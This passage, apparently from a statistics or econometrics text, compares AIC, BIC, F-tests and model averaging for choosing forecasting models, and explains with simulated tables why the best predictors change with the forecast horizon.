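| 4 | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 4.2% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With one useless predictor, AIC selects the larger model about 16 percent of the time even with a million observations, because its significance level doesn't fall as data accumulate. BIC's significance level falls toward zero, so with enough data it almost always picks the smallest correct model, a property called consistency. For one added predictor, BIC is stricter than a 5 percent test once n passes about 47. For two, its significance level is 1/n.

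In large samples, AIC becomes stricter than a 5% test at q = 8, where its significance level drops to 4.2 percent from 5.1 percent at q = 7. With 100 observations, the F-test's critical value for eight predictors is still slightly above AIC's, so AIC remains looser. AIC's levels across values of q are close to those that Giles, Lieberman and Giles found for the thresholds with the least maximum regret, since both sets of critical values stay near 2.

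In small samples with many coefficients, AIC is much looser than the table suggests. In the example with 30 observations and a tenth coefficient, its critical value for F is only 1.38, which a useless predictor exceeds about 25 percent of the time. AICc raises the critical value to 3.70, which lowers that probability to about 7 percent.

Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, checked the false-positive rate on 1,000 artificial datasets of 150 observations each, in which one predictor had a real effect and another had none. The model with both predictors had the lowest score in 12.8 percent of the datasets. A model with only the useless predictor scored lower than a model with no predictors in 13.8 percent. Both rates are a little below 15.7 percent, partly because their reported scores match AICc,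 which has a slightly larger penalty.

The loose threshold also helps keep weak predictors that matter. Sutherland and colleagues simulated another dataset of 200 observations, with four predictors that had real effects and two that had none. AIC kept the first four and dropped the other two. Two of those it kept had p-values of 0.067 and 0.154, so a 5% test would have dropped them. This was a single dataset, and AIC would not always separate the predictors correctly, but it shows why a model chosen by AIC often contains predictors that are not significant at the 5% level.

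Some forecasters choose a model with AIC and then drop any added predictor that isn't significant at 5%. With one added predictor, this is the same as using the 5% test from the start, because F has to exceed both critical values and the 5% one is higher. If the extra test uses different evidence, the combined rule can be far stricter than either step alone. Costantini and Kunst, in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test* (2011), put AIC's significance level at around 14% and calculated that adding an independent 5% test would reduce it to 0.7%.

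Neither criterion accounts for a search over many candidates. If a forecaster tests 20 useless predictors that are unrelated to each other, adding each one separately to the smaller model, the chance that at least one lowers the AIC is about 97 percent. For BIC with 100 observations, the chance is about 48 percent.

### What a difference in scores means

An AIC or BIC score has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units of the data and the constants in the formula. Changing either shifts both models' scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Some programs divide the criteria by n, the number of observations. This doesn't affect the ranking, but with 100 observations it turns a difference of 2 into 0.02. Hansen's chapter advises against dividing by n because it makes differences harder to interpret.

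For BIC, a difference of D means odds of exp(D/2) to 1. A difference of 2 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, which is weak evidence, and a difference of 10 gives odds of 148 to 1. These odds depend on the prior built into BIC and on the assumption that the models were equally likely beforehand. As the table of priors showed, changing the prior can reverse a small difference, but most reasonable changes would not reverse a difference of 10 in favor of the larger model.

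*Using Bonferroni, BIC and AIC to assess evidence for alternative biological pathways*, a study of fertility data, contrasts this with AIC, finding that a difference in AIC has no direct interpretation. For regressions, however, dividing a small AIC difference by n gives the proportional difference in estimated MSFE, because AIC is approximately n times the logarithm of the estimated MSFE. In the inflation example, the difference of 1.92 means that including unemployment should lower the MSFE by about 1.9 percent.

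The same difference in AIC therefore matters less for forecasting when there are more data. With 100 observations, a difference of 10 corresponds to a reduction of about 10 percent in the MSFE. With 10,000 observations, it corresponds to a reduction of about 0.1 percent. The evidence that the added predictor belongs in the model is strong in both cases, but in the second a forecaster might reasonably decide that the predictor isn't worth collecting.

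The common rule of thumb that models within 2 AIC points of the best one are serious competitors is misleading for nested models. Adding a predictor can never worsen the fit, so a model with one extra predictor can have an AIC at most 2 points higher than the smaller model's. The larger model would therefore count as a competitor even if unemployment explained nothing. In one of Sutherland and colleagues' simulated datasets, adding the useless predictor raised the AIC by 1.95.

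If adding one predictor lowers a model's AIC by 2 points, the likelihood ratio statistic is 4, which is significant at the 5 percent level. A useless predictor can raise the AIC by at most 2 points. Forecasters sometimes convert AIC differences into "Akaike weights", which are proportional to exp(−AIC/2) and add up to 1. When two models are compared, the 2-point limit means that the weight on the larger model can't fall below about 27 percent, even if its one extra predictor is useless.

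BIC similarly limits the smaller model's lead to q ln n points. With one added predictor and 100 observations, the limit is 4.6 points, or odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 10 points would require more than 22,000 observations. Strong evidence for leaving out a single predictor is therefore much harder to obtain than strong evidence for including it.

The cutoffs are conventions. *Zero adjusted models with applications to analysing helminths count data*, a study of parasitic worms, treats models as indistinguishable when they differ by less than 4 points, and applies this cutoff to both AIC and BIC. But with 100 observations and q = 1, the larger model needs a likelihood ratio statistic of 6 to lead by 4 points under AIC, and 8.6 under BIC.

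AIC differences also vary from sample to sample. For a nested pair, the larger model's average lead is about λ − q, where λ is the signal strength, so it is zero when the two models forecast equally well. With one added predictor, the standard deviation of the lead is then about 2.4, and the larger model would be ahead by more than 2 points in 16 percent of samples and by more than 10 in fewer than 1 percent.

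*Information Criteria for Deciding between Normal Regression Models* (2013) proposes a formal test of whether an AIC difference is larger than this kind of variation would produce. The test assumes that both models are misspecified, so it doesn't suit a nested pair in which the smaller model may be correct. For such a pair, Clark and McCracken's F-test for equal forecast accuracy addresses the same problem. With 100 observations, its 10% critical value of 5.22 corresponds to an AIC lead of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.92 in the inflation example.

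## Deciding between AIC and BIC when they disagree at one horizon

In the inflation example, AIC selects the model with unemployment and BIC selects the one without it, because F lies between their critical values of 1.96 and 4.57. Across that range, the estimated signal strength λ runs from about 1 (the break-even point) to 3.6, so the best guess is that including unemployment helps a little, or at least does no harm.

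In a sample of 100, AIC and BIC disagree about 13 percent of the time if the added predictor is useless, 28 percent if λ is 4 and 14 percent if λ is 9. *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026) reports that they disagreed on a record of cod livers from 1859 to 2012. It also warns that the simplicity of the two criteria may have encouraged uncritical use, especially of AIC. The choice between them depends on what the forecaster wants the model for.

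### Finding the true model

BIC suits a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment belongs in the equation. Unlike AIC, it is consistent, so with enough data it almost always selects the smallest correct model.

A useless predictor improves the fit by a random amount that doesn't tend to grow with the sample size n. BIC's penalty grows with ln n, so it eventually exceeds this improvement, while AIC's fixed penalty sometimes doesn't. A predictor with a real effect improves the fit in proportion to n, which grows faster than ln n, so BIC eventually includes it. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) makes a similar argument for factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones. A constant penalty is also too small there to offset the random gains in fit from unnecessary factors.

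But "eventually" can be a very long time. Take the earlier example in which unemployment has a true coefficient of 0.05, so that including it improves the forecast only with more than 400 quarters of data. This table shows how often each criterion would include it, and how often BIC would include a useless predictor:

| Quarters of data | λ | AIC includes unemployment | BIC includes unemployment | BIC includes a useless predictor |
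|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 35% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 57% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 3,200 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 25 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 0.2% |

BIC needs 800 years of data to have an even chance of including unemployment, while AIC needs about 200. For most of those 800 years, BIC leaves out a predictor that is real and worth including. The simulations in *Does BIC Estimate and Forecast Better than AIC?* (Medel and Salgado, 2012) also favored BIC only when the samples were long.

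BIC's stricter penalty is useful when wrongly including a variable is expensive. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers deciding which genes to study in costly experiments. AIC might select several genes whose effects are too small to confirm in a follow-up study of similar size.

### Forecasting when no candidate is true

The case for AIC starts from the possibility that the true process is more complex than any candidate model. For example, inflation might depend on all its past values, with an effect that fades at longer lags but never reaches zero. No model with a finite number of lags is then true, and the best number of lags for forecasting increases with the sample size, because more data make it possible to estimate weaker effects.

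A criterion is efficient if the model it selects forecasts about as well as the best candidate in large samples. The comparison uses excess error, the part of the MSFE above the unavoidable error variance σ². If it used the total MSFE, almost any reasonable method would look efficient, because the excess is small compared with σ² in a large sample.

Shibata proved in 1980 that AIC is efficient for autoregressions of this kind, assuming that the forecaster selects the model on one series and then forecasts an independent series from the same process. In practice, forecasters predict the next value of the series they used to select the model. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, proved that AIC is efficient in that case too, under somewhat stronger conditions.

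AIC can also need many observations to become efficient. In Ing and Wei's simulations, the excess error after selection by AIC was 1.23 to 3.48 times that of the best fixed number of lags with 60 observations, and 1.26 to 1.99 times with 1,000.

Ding and colleagues compared the criteria on simulated series of 500 observations, with up to 15 lags to choose from. Their efficiency score is the lowest excess error among the candidates divided by that of the selected model, so 1 is the best possible score:

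| True process | AIC's score | BIC's score | Average lags, AIC | Average lags, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lags | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| 10 lags | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |
| Infinitely many lags | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |

The second row is the most informative for a practical forecaster. The true model is one of the candidates, yet the model AIC selects forecasts better because 500 observations are too few to estimate all ten lags well. Having the true model among the candidates therefore justifies using BIC for forecasting only if that model is small relative to the amount of data.

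These results apply to long lists of candidates. With only two fixed models, both criteria select the larger one as the sample grows if unemployment has any effect, and BIC gives better forecasts if it has none. Efficiency is therefore not a reason to prefer AIC for the inflation pair. A better reason is that, in samples of realistic size, BIC is more likely to drop a weak predictor that would improve the forecast.

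### Why no criterion can do both

As *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains, Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no selection method for regressions can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A method is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case loss, over all possible values of the true coefficients, stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest worst-case loss any method could achieve, however large the sample grows.

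The table below shows this for one added predictor. Like the earlier table of F-test thresholds, it gives the average addition to the MSFE in units of σ²/n and treats the error variance as known, so the F thresholds are 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC.

| Signal strength λ | Never add | Always add | AIC | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
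| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.73 | 3.79 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 2.34 | 5.13 |
| Worst case | Unlimited | 1 | 1.65 | 2.82 | 5.16 |

Always adding the predictor is the minimax choice, with a loss of 1 whatever the predictor's coefficient. AIC's worst-case loss is 1.65 at any sample size, while BIC's grows with the sample size and reaches 7.7 at a million observations.

BIC performs worst when λ is close to its threshold, because the predictor is then strong enough to matter but BIC still excludes it about half the time. Any consistent threshold rule has this problem. The threshold must rise without limit to exclude useless predictors with a probability approaching 1, and as it rises, so does the forecast accuracy lost by omitting a predictor near the threshold.

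*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) shows that the conflict disappears if the researcher can rule out certain parameter values, which in the table are the intermediate ones. A researcher who knew that λ was either zero or far above BIC's threshold could use BIC and lose very little. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends Yang's result to mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups.

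When the models differ by one predictor, the choice between AIC and BIC has little effect on forecasts. With an error variance of 1, BIC adds at most 0.028 to the MSFE with 100 observations and 0.0005 with 10,000. As the sample grows, BIC's worst-case loss rises relative to AIC's, but both become negligible.

With 100 observations, AIC gives a lower average loss than BIC when λ is above about 0.9. A forecaster doesn't know λ but may know something about the kind of predictor. Suppose candidates like unemployment are either useless or have a λ of 4. AIC's average loss is 0.37 higher than BIC's for a useless candidate and 1.09 lower for a useful one, so BIC is better on average only if more than three quarters of the candidates are useless. This fits the earlier advice to keep loose thresholds for a few plausible predictors, but BIC is safer for a long list of speculative ones.

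### Attempts to combine their strengths

Yang's theorem shows that no method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal, but a method could still be consistent when a small true model exists and efficient when none does. The simplest attempt at such a method is the Hannan–Quinn criterion, whose penalty per coefficient is slightly more than 2 ln(ln n). This is about 3.1 with 100 observations and 3.9 with 1,000, between the penalties of AIC and BIC.

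Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, proved that choosing the number of lags with the Hannan–Quinn criterion gives efficient forecasts both when the true number of lags is finite and when the effects of past values fade exponentially. If the effects fade more slowly, in proportion to a power of the lag, only criteria whose penalty approaches AIC's value of 2 are efficient.

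Ing proposed a two-stage method to cover all three cases. The forecaster applies a BIC-type criterion to the full sample and to an early part of it. If both select the same number of lags, a finite true model is plausible and the forecaster keeps that choice. If the full sample selects more lags, the forecaster uses AIC.

These are some of Ing's simulation results for 1,000 observations. Each entry is the excess error under AIC divided by the excess error under the other method, so a number above 1 means the other method forecast better than AIC. The two-stage results use roughly the first 145 observations as the early part.

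| True process | BIC | Hannan–Quinn | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag | 4.07 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| Infinitely many lags, fading quickly | 1.08 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Infinitely many lags, fading slowly | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Infinitely many lags, fading very slowly | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The two-stage method was never much worse than AIC and was far better when the true model had one lag. Hannan–Quinn did at least as well in three of the four cases and is simpler to use.

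The bridge criterion, from *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015), is also intended for long lists of lags. It penalizes the first few coefficients heavily and further ones progressively less, and it considers only models no larger than the one AIC selects. In Ding and colleagues' simulations, it scored 0.93, 0.67 and 0.76 for the three processes, close to the better of AIC and BIC in each case.

Liu and Yang proposed a "parametricness index" in 2011 to measure whether the data behave as if a small true model exists. Ding and colleagues use a version that rises from 0 to 1 as the bridge criterion's choice moves from AIC's to BIC's. If AIC selects nine lags, BIC five and the bridge criterion eight, the index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, which favors AIC. In their simulations, the index averaged 0.93 with three true lags, 0.35 with ten and 0.13 with infinitely many.

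In 2015 Zhang and Yang suggested using cross-validation to choose between AIC and BIC. The forecaster applies each criterion to part of the data, forecasts the rest with each selected model, and repeats this for other splits. The forecaster then selects the final model by applying the criterion with the lower average error to the full sample.

Most of these methods help little with a single pair of models, because they depend on how the selected size changes along a list of models. With 100 observations, the bridge criterion's extra penalty for a third coefficient is about 7.2, larger than BIC's 4.6. Ing's method would usually keep BIC's choice, since a predictor too weak for BIC to select in the full sample is unlikely to be selected in a small part of it.

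### Letting past forecasts decide

Another option is to ignore both criteria and compare simulated forecasts, each made using a model estimated only on earlier data, as Clark and McCracken did for the output gap. The forecaster then chooses the model with the lower average squared error.

*On the selection of forecasting models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2006) compares choosing models by simulated forecasts with choosing them by information criteria. According to the abstract of the 2003 European Central Bank working paper version, information criteria can consistently find the best approximating model in a stable environment. Selection by simulated forecasts retains a positive probability of choosing too large a model, which raises the forecast error. The consistency result applies to criteria such as BIC, whose penalty grows with the sample size, but not to AIC.

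Ing's results help explain why. In large samples, choosing an autoregression by simulated forecasts is as accurate as using an information criterion with a penalty per coefficient of

1 + ln(1/δ) / (1 − δ)

where δ is the share of the sample that comes before the first forecast. If δ is one half, the penalty is 2.39, and if δ is 0.8, it is 2.12. Both are close to AIC's value of 2, and neither grows with the sample. To obtain a growing penalty, the forecaster has to let δ shrink toward zero as data accumulate.

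Simulated forecasts also add noise to the choice. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, studied predictors whose coefficients are about as small as their estimation error. With such predictors, BIC almost always selects the smallest model in large samples. In the 2015 version of the paper, they found that models chosen by AIC produced more accurate forecasts than models chosen by simulated forecasts for many coefficient values. The ranking often reversed when they used bagging, which repeats the selection on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results. Bagging is therefore worth considering for a forecaster who chooses by simulated forecasts.

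Inoue and Kilian's comparison assumes a stable relationship. If the relationship changes and the models don't allow for it, both approaches can select a model with a higher MSFE than the best candidate.

### Averaging instead of choosing

When AIC and BIC disagree, the data may be unable to settle which model is better. *A likelihood-based Bayesian inference framework* (2025) draws this conclusion from simulations of movement that switches between forward and backward states. BIC was more reliable when direct switching between the states was rare, and AIC when it was more frequent. The paper warns against trusting either criterion when they disagree about a single track.

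A forecaster can then average the two forecasts. The weights can be the Akaike weights described earlier, or weights from the same formula with BIC in place of AIC. *The exponential distribution of the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun* (2025), a study of word order, describes both kinds of weights.

In the inflation example, averaging gives the larger model a weight of 72 percent with AIC and 42 percent with BIC, which is the probability calculated earlier. Choosing a single model would give it a weight of 100 percent with AIC and zero with BIC, so averaging greatly reduces the practical effect of the disagreement.

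It usually reduces the forecast error as well. This table uses the same units and assumptions as the previous one, with 100 observations:

| Signal strength λ | Choose by AIC | Average with AIC weights | Choose by BIC | Average with BIC weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 1.25 |
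| 9 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 2.50 |

Averaging the two models beats choosing one in every case except choosing by AIC at λ = 9, where the larger model is clearly better and giving the smaller one any weight makes the forecast worse. Equal weights have the lowest loss at λ = 1 and λ = 4, but their loss grows without limit as the predictor gets stronger.

If λ were known, the best weight on the larger model would be λ/(1 + λ). At break-even this weight is one half, and the averaged forecast has half the loss of either model alone. Averaging halves both the noise from estimating the coefficient and the error from omitting it, so each adds a quarter of its full squared error. In the inflation example, the estimated λ of 2.9 gives a weight of 74 percent, close to the AIC weight.

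With several added predictors, a forecaster can average the forecasts from models that use every combination of them. Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, choose the weight on each model by minimizing an estimate of the forecast risk. In their simulations, this method compared favorably with AIC and BIC weights. They also applied it to stock returns.

*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) instead presents a method that allows the best model to change as the sample grows. The method can predict with the smaller model while data are scarce and switch to the larger one later. Model selection with this method is consistent in typical cases where a true model exists, and model averaging with it achieves the minimax rate in some cases where none exists.

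Any averaged forecast that gives weight to the larger model still needs the added predictor, so a company using it has to keep paying for that data series or choose the smaller model.

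## Why the right set of predictors changes with the horizon

The F-test, AIC and BIC may favor one of two nested models at h = 1 and the other at h = 4. Overlapping errors cause some of these changes by distorting all three tools at longer horizons. But the favored model would often change even without this distortion, because a predictor that helps to forecast next quarter may be useless for forecasting next year, or the reverse.

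### A signal that fades

Suppose that y depends on the previous value of one predictor:

y(t+1) = b x(t) + noise

The predictor x follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, so each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock. It explains 10 percent of the variance of y one period ahead (R² = 0.10). The smaller model has only a constant, and the larger model adds x(t). There are 100 observations at every horizon.

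To forecast y four periods ahead, the forecaster would ideally know x three periods from now. Today's x is a rough guide to that value, because only about half of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) carries over. The coefficient on x(t) in a direct forecast of y(t+h) is b times 0.8 to the power h − 1. The explained variance depends on the square of this coefficient, so it is multiplied by 0.64 with each extra period.

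The table shows how this affects the signal strength λ and the average F, which is about 1 + λ. The last three columns give the chance that each method adds x.

| h | R² | λ | Average F | AIC adds x | 5% F-test adds x | BIC adds x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.064 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 89% | 74% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.041 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 75% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.026 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 60% | 37% | 31% |
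| 5 | 0.017 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 47% | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 37% | 18% | 14% |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 30% | 13% | 10% |

These figures ignore the overlap between successive errors, which is slight in this example because most of each error is fresh noise.

For this pair of models, the critical values of F are 1.98 for AIC, 3.94 for the 5% test and 4.62 for BIC. The average F falls below the F-test and BIC values at h = 4 and below the AIC value at h = 7. Including x stops improving forecasts on average when λ drops below 1, which also happens between h = 6 and h = 7. Based on the average F, AIC therefore drops x at about the right horizon, while BIC and the F-test drop it two or three periods too early.

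In a single sample, the result is much less predictable. F's distribution is skewed, with a few very large values pulling up the average. A method can therefore reject x more than half the time even when the average F is above the method's critical value. BIC does this at h = 3 and AIC at h = 5 and h = 6. At h = 4, AIC has a 40 percent chance of dropping a predictor that would improve the forecast, and BIC has a 69 percent chance.

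These mistakes harm the forecast less as the horizon lengthens. Including x lowers the MSFE by about 9 percent at h = 1, but by only 1.6 percent at h = 4 and by almost nothing at h = 6. The methods are most likely to disagree at the horizons where including x has little effect on the forecast.

The signal fades more slowly when the predictor is more persistent, meaning that more of its current value carries over to the next period. If x had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 and the same R² at h = 1, λ would fall to 0.6 by h = 3, and x would no longer be worth including. With a coefficient of 0.95, λ would still be 7.9 at h = 4. If two predictors look equally good for forecasting next quarter, the more persistent one is therefore usually the better choice for forecasting next year.

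Increasing the sample from 100 to 400 observations quadruples λ at every horizon, but λ shrinks by more than a third with each period added to the horizon. The larger sample therefore keeps x useful for only about three more periods.

### How much weight an estimated model deserves

Averaging the two models' forecasts avoids an abrupt switch between models at one horizon. In the paper on multi-step selection, Hansen calculated how the best weight on the larger model changes with the horizon when a series follows a first-order autoregression with a mean of zero. The larger model forecasts the series from its latest value with an estimated coefficient, and the smaller model always forecasts zero. For each case, Hansen simulated 100,000 samples of 50 observations and found the weight that minimized the MSFE.

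The best weight was close to 1 for one-period forecasts at every degree of persistence shown. It declined as the horizon lengthened, and for 12-period forecasts it was close to zero for all but the most persistent series. At any horizon, the best weight was higher for more persistent series.

The formula λ/(1 + λ) from the discussion of averaging explains most of why the right set of predictors changes with the horizon. For a series with a coefficient of 0.5 and 50 observations, λ is 16.7 at h = 1, which gives the larger model a weight of 0.94. At h = 4, λ is only 0.2 and the weight is 0.16, or slightly less after allowing for overlapping errors.

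A forecaster who uses the same averaging weights at every horizon will therefore rely too much on the larger model at long horizons, or too little on it at short ones.

### Totals over several periods

The signal fades in the first example because the target is the value of y in period h alone. With a cumulated target, such as total sales over the next year, it can strengthen at first. Here is the R² for the original predictor, with its coefficient of 0.8, when the target is the sum of y over the next h periods:

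| Periods in the total (h) | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.12 |

A high x today raises y next period and, by a little less, in the period after. These effects add up, while much of the noise in different periods cancels out. Over two periods, the total effect of x is 1 + 0.8, or 1.8 times the effect in one. The explained variance is therefore 1.8 squared, or 3.24 times as large, while the total variance is only 2.16 times as large, so the R² rises. In later periods, today's x has little effect on y, but each period adds as much noise as before, so the R² eventually falls.

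The choice of target can change the result for a weaker predictor. Suppose that x explains only 3 percent of the variance of y one period ahead and everything else stays the same:

- For next period's value, λ is 3.1 and F averages 4.1, which is above the critical value for the 5% test but below BIC's.
- For the value in period 4, λ is 0.8 and F averages 1.8. This is too low for all three methods, and including x would make the forecast slightly worse.
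- For the total over four periods, the R² is 0.06 and λ is 6.6. F averages at least 7.6, which is high enough for all three methods, and including x improves the forecast.

Economists have studied this pattern mainly in stock returns. Campbell's *Why Long Horizons* shows that when returns have a persistent predictable component, a longer horizon may raise the regression's R². In Campbell's simulations, long-horizon tests that used standard large-sample critical values were seriously distorted, although some versions kept a power advantage.

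A higher R² isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the predictor matters. In the original example, λ doubles from 11 at h = 1 to 22 for the four-period total. But successive totals share three of their four periods, and this overlap makes the sampling variance of the coefficient about three times what the ordinary formula gives. The evidence for x is therefore weaker at h = 4, even though including it lowers the MSFE by about 15 percent, compared with 9 percent at h = 1.

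Overlap also raises the R² of useless predictors. If x had no effect on y, its R² in a sample of 100 would average about 1 percent at h = 1, 3 percent for the four-period total and 6 percent for the twelve-period total. An R² that rises with the horizon could therefore come from a real effect that accumulates or from overlap alone.

Results at several horizons may also look like repeated confirmation when they are nearly the same result. According to *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, if returns are unpredictable and the predictor is as persistent as the dividend yield, the estimated coefficients have a correlation of 99 percent between the one- and two-year horizons and 94 percent between one and five years. If chance produces a large coefficient at one year, it will almost certainly produce one at two years too.

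### Predictors that work with a delay

A predictor can also be useless at h = 1 but useful at longer horizons when it affects the target through another variable. Suppose a roof tile manufacturer forecasts monthly sales. Sales depend on the previous month's housing starts, and starts depend on the building permits issued the month before that. Starts explain 20 percent of the variance of next month's sales, permits explain half the variance of next month's starts, and neither variable has any persistence of its own.

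With 100 months of data, the signal strength of each predictor, given the other, is:

| Months ahead | Housing starts | Building permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

To forecast next month's sales, the manufacturer needs only housing starts, since this month's permits haven't yet led to any construction. To forecast sales in two months, permits are the only useful predictor, because today's starts will already have had their effect. If the manufacturer chose its predictors at h = 1 and used them in a direct forecast for h = 2, it would leave out permits.

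Economists say that x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x improve the forecast of y one period ahead, given the other available information. *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series* (Renault and Dufour, 1998) extended this definition to any horizon h. When the forecaster uses other variables besides x and y, x may improve the forecast at a longer horizon even if it doesn't one period ahead. *Simple robust two-stage estimation and inference for generalized impulse responses* (2024) illustrates this with a three-variable chain like the one from permits to sales.

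The forecaster has to check only a limited number of horizons. Suppose each of m variables depends on the last p values of all of them. If x doesn't help to forecast y at any horizon up to (m − 2)p + 1, it won't help at any longer horizon. With two variables, this limit is 1, so a predictor that is useless one period ahead is useless at every horizon. In the roof tile example, which has three variables and one lag, the limit is 2.

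Dufour, Pelletier and Renault (2006), in *Short run and long run causality in time series*, looked for delayed effects in monthly US data from 1965 to 1996. Their four variables were real GDP, the price level, the federal funds rate (the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight) and nonborrowed reserves, a measure of the money that banks hold without borrowing it from the central bank. They converted all four to growth rates and ran a separate regression for every horizon from 1 to 24 months. These are some of their p-values, which they obtained by simulation:

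| Months ahead | Funds rate as a predictor of GDP | GDP as a predictor of the funds rate | Reserves as a predictor of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.157 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
| 18 | 0.040 | 0.898 | 0.883 |
| 24 | 0.286 | 0.860 | 0.562 |

GDP and reserves follow the fading pattern of the first example. The funds rate isn't significant for GDP in the first two months, but is significant at the 10% level from month 3 to month 20, and at the 5% level from month 7 to month 18. Dufour and colleagues suggest that investment could explain the delay. When a company cancels a new factory because borrowing has become expensive, output falls over many months but changes little in the first.

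Dufour and colleagues ran 288 tests, covering 12 pairs of variables at 24 horizons, and about 29 would be significant at the 10% level by chance. The result for the funds rate is stronger, with p-values as low as 0.001, but neighboring horizons share much of the same data, so they aren't separate confirmations. The monthly GDP figures are also estimates made from quarterly data, so the exact month when the effect begins is uncertain.

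A variable that affects the target through another variable isn't necessarily a useful predictor. In the same data, reserves helped to forecast the funds rate one month ahead, and the funds rate helped to forecast GDP at longer horizons, but reserves were not significant for GDP at any of the 24 horizons. The effect weakens at each link, as in the roof tile example, where permits explain half as much as starts do.

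### When the list of predictors grows

When variables affect one another in a long chain, the number of predictors with nonzero coefficients can grow greatly with the horizon. Dettaa and Wang (2024), in *Sparse VARs Do Not Imply Sparse Local Projections*, show this for a system in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. In a simple version with 20 variables, each variable's value next period is the average of its own current value and that of the variable after it in the chain, plus noise. Forecasting the first variable one period ahead requires two predictors. Forecasting it two periods ahead requires three, because the third variable affects the second. The number rises by one each period until all 20 variables have nonzero coefficients at h = 19.

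The most important predictor changes too. For the first variable in the chain, these are the coefficients at two horizons:

| Predictor | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own latest value | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Second variable | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third variable | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fourth variable | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fifth variable | 0 | 0.06 |

At h = 4, the third variable has the largest coefficient, although it has no direct effect on the target. The coefficient on the target's own latest value has fallen almost to zero.

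Dettaa and Wang conclude that having few relevant predictors at h = 1 does not justify assuming there are few at every horizon. But a forecaster also needs a nonzero coefficient to be large enough to be worth estimating. The coefficients of 0.06 may be too small, so the best forecasting model at h = 4 could have three predictors even though the true model has five. As the horizon lengthens further, more predictors become relevant but their average coefficient shrinks, so with a limited sample the number worth estimating eventually falls.

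### Lags that drop out and return

The number of lags can change in a less regular way. Ing (2004), in *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order*, points out that a series that needs two lags for a one-step forecast may need only one at a longer horizon. One of the series in Ing's simulations is

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) − 0.81 x(t−1) + noise

Substituting this equation into itself gives the coefficients for longer horizons:

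| h | Coefficient on x(t) | Coefficient on x(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 3 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.66 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0 |

The series tends to move in a cycle of six periods. A high value today, x(t), suggests a low value in three periods and another high one in six, and x(t−1) adds nothing to either forecast. At h = 2 and h = 5, the target comes three and six periods after x(t−1), so the forecaster needs only x(t−1).

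Suppose the smaller model contains only x(t) and the larger one adds x(t−1). The larger model is the right choice at h = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the smaller one at h = 3 and 6. An F-test that switches between the models in this way is correct at every horizon, though the pattern might look like a programming error.

The coefficients are exactly zero only because −0.81 is minus the square of 0.9. Real data will rarely satisfy this condition, but a coefficient close to zero has much the same effect in a sample of ordinary size.

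The opposite can also happen, when a model that is complete at h = 1 lacks a predictor at h = 2. Hsu, Ing and Tong, in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family*, give the example

y(t+1) = a w(t) + noise

where w follows a second-order autoregression:

w(t+1) = θ1 w(t) + θ2 w(t−1) + shock

A model with only w(t) is correct for forecasting y one period ahead. Two periods ahead, y depends on w(t+1), which depends on both w(t) and w(t−1), so the correct forecast is

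aθ1 w(t) + aθ2 w(t−1)

The change in horizon alone has made a model with only w(t) misspecified, and its errors are now correlated with earlier values of w.

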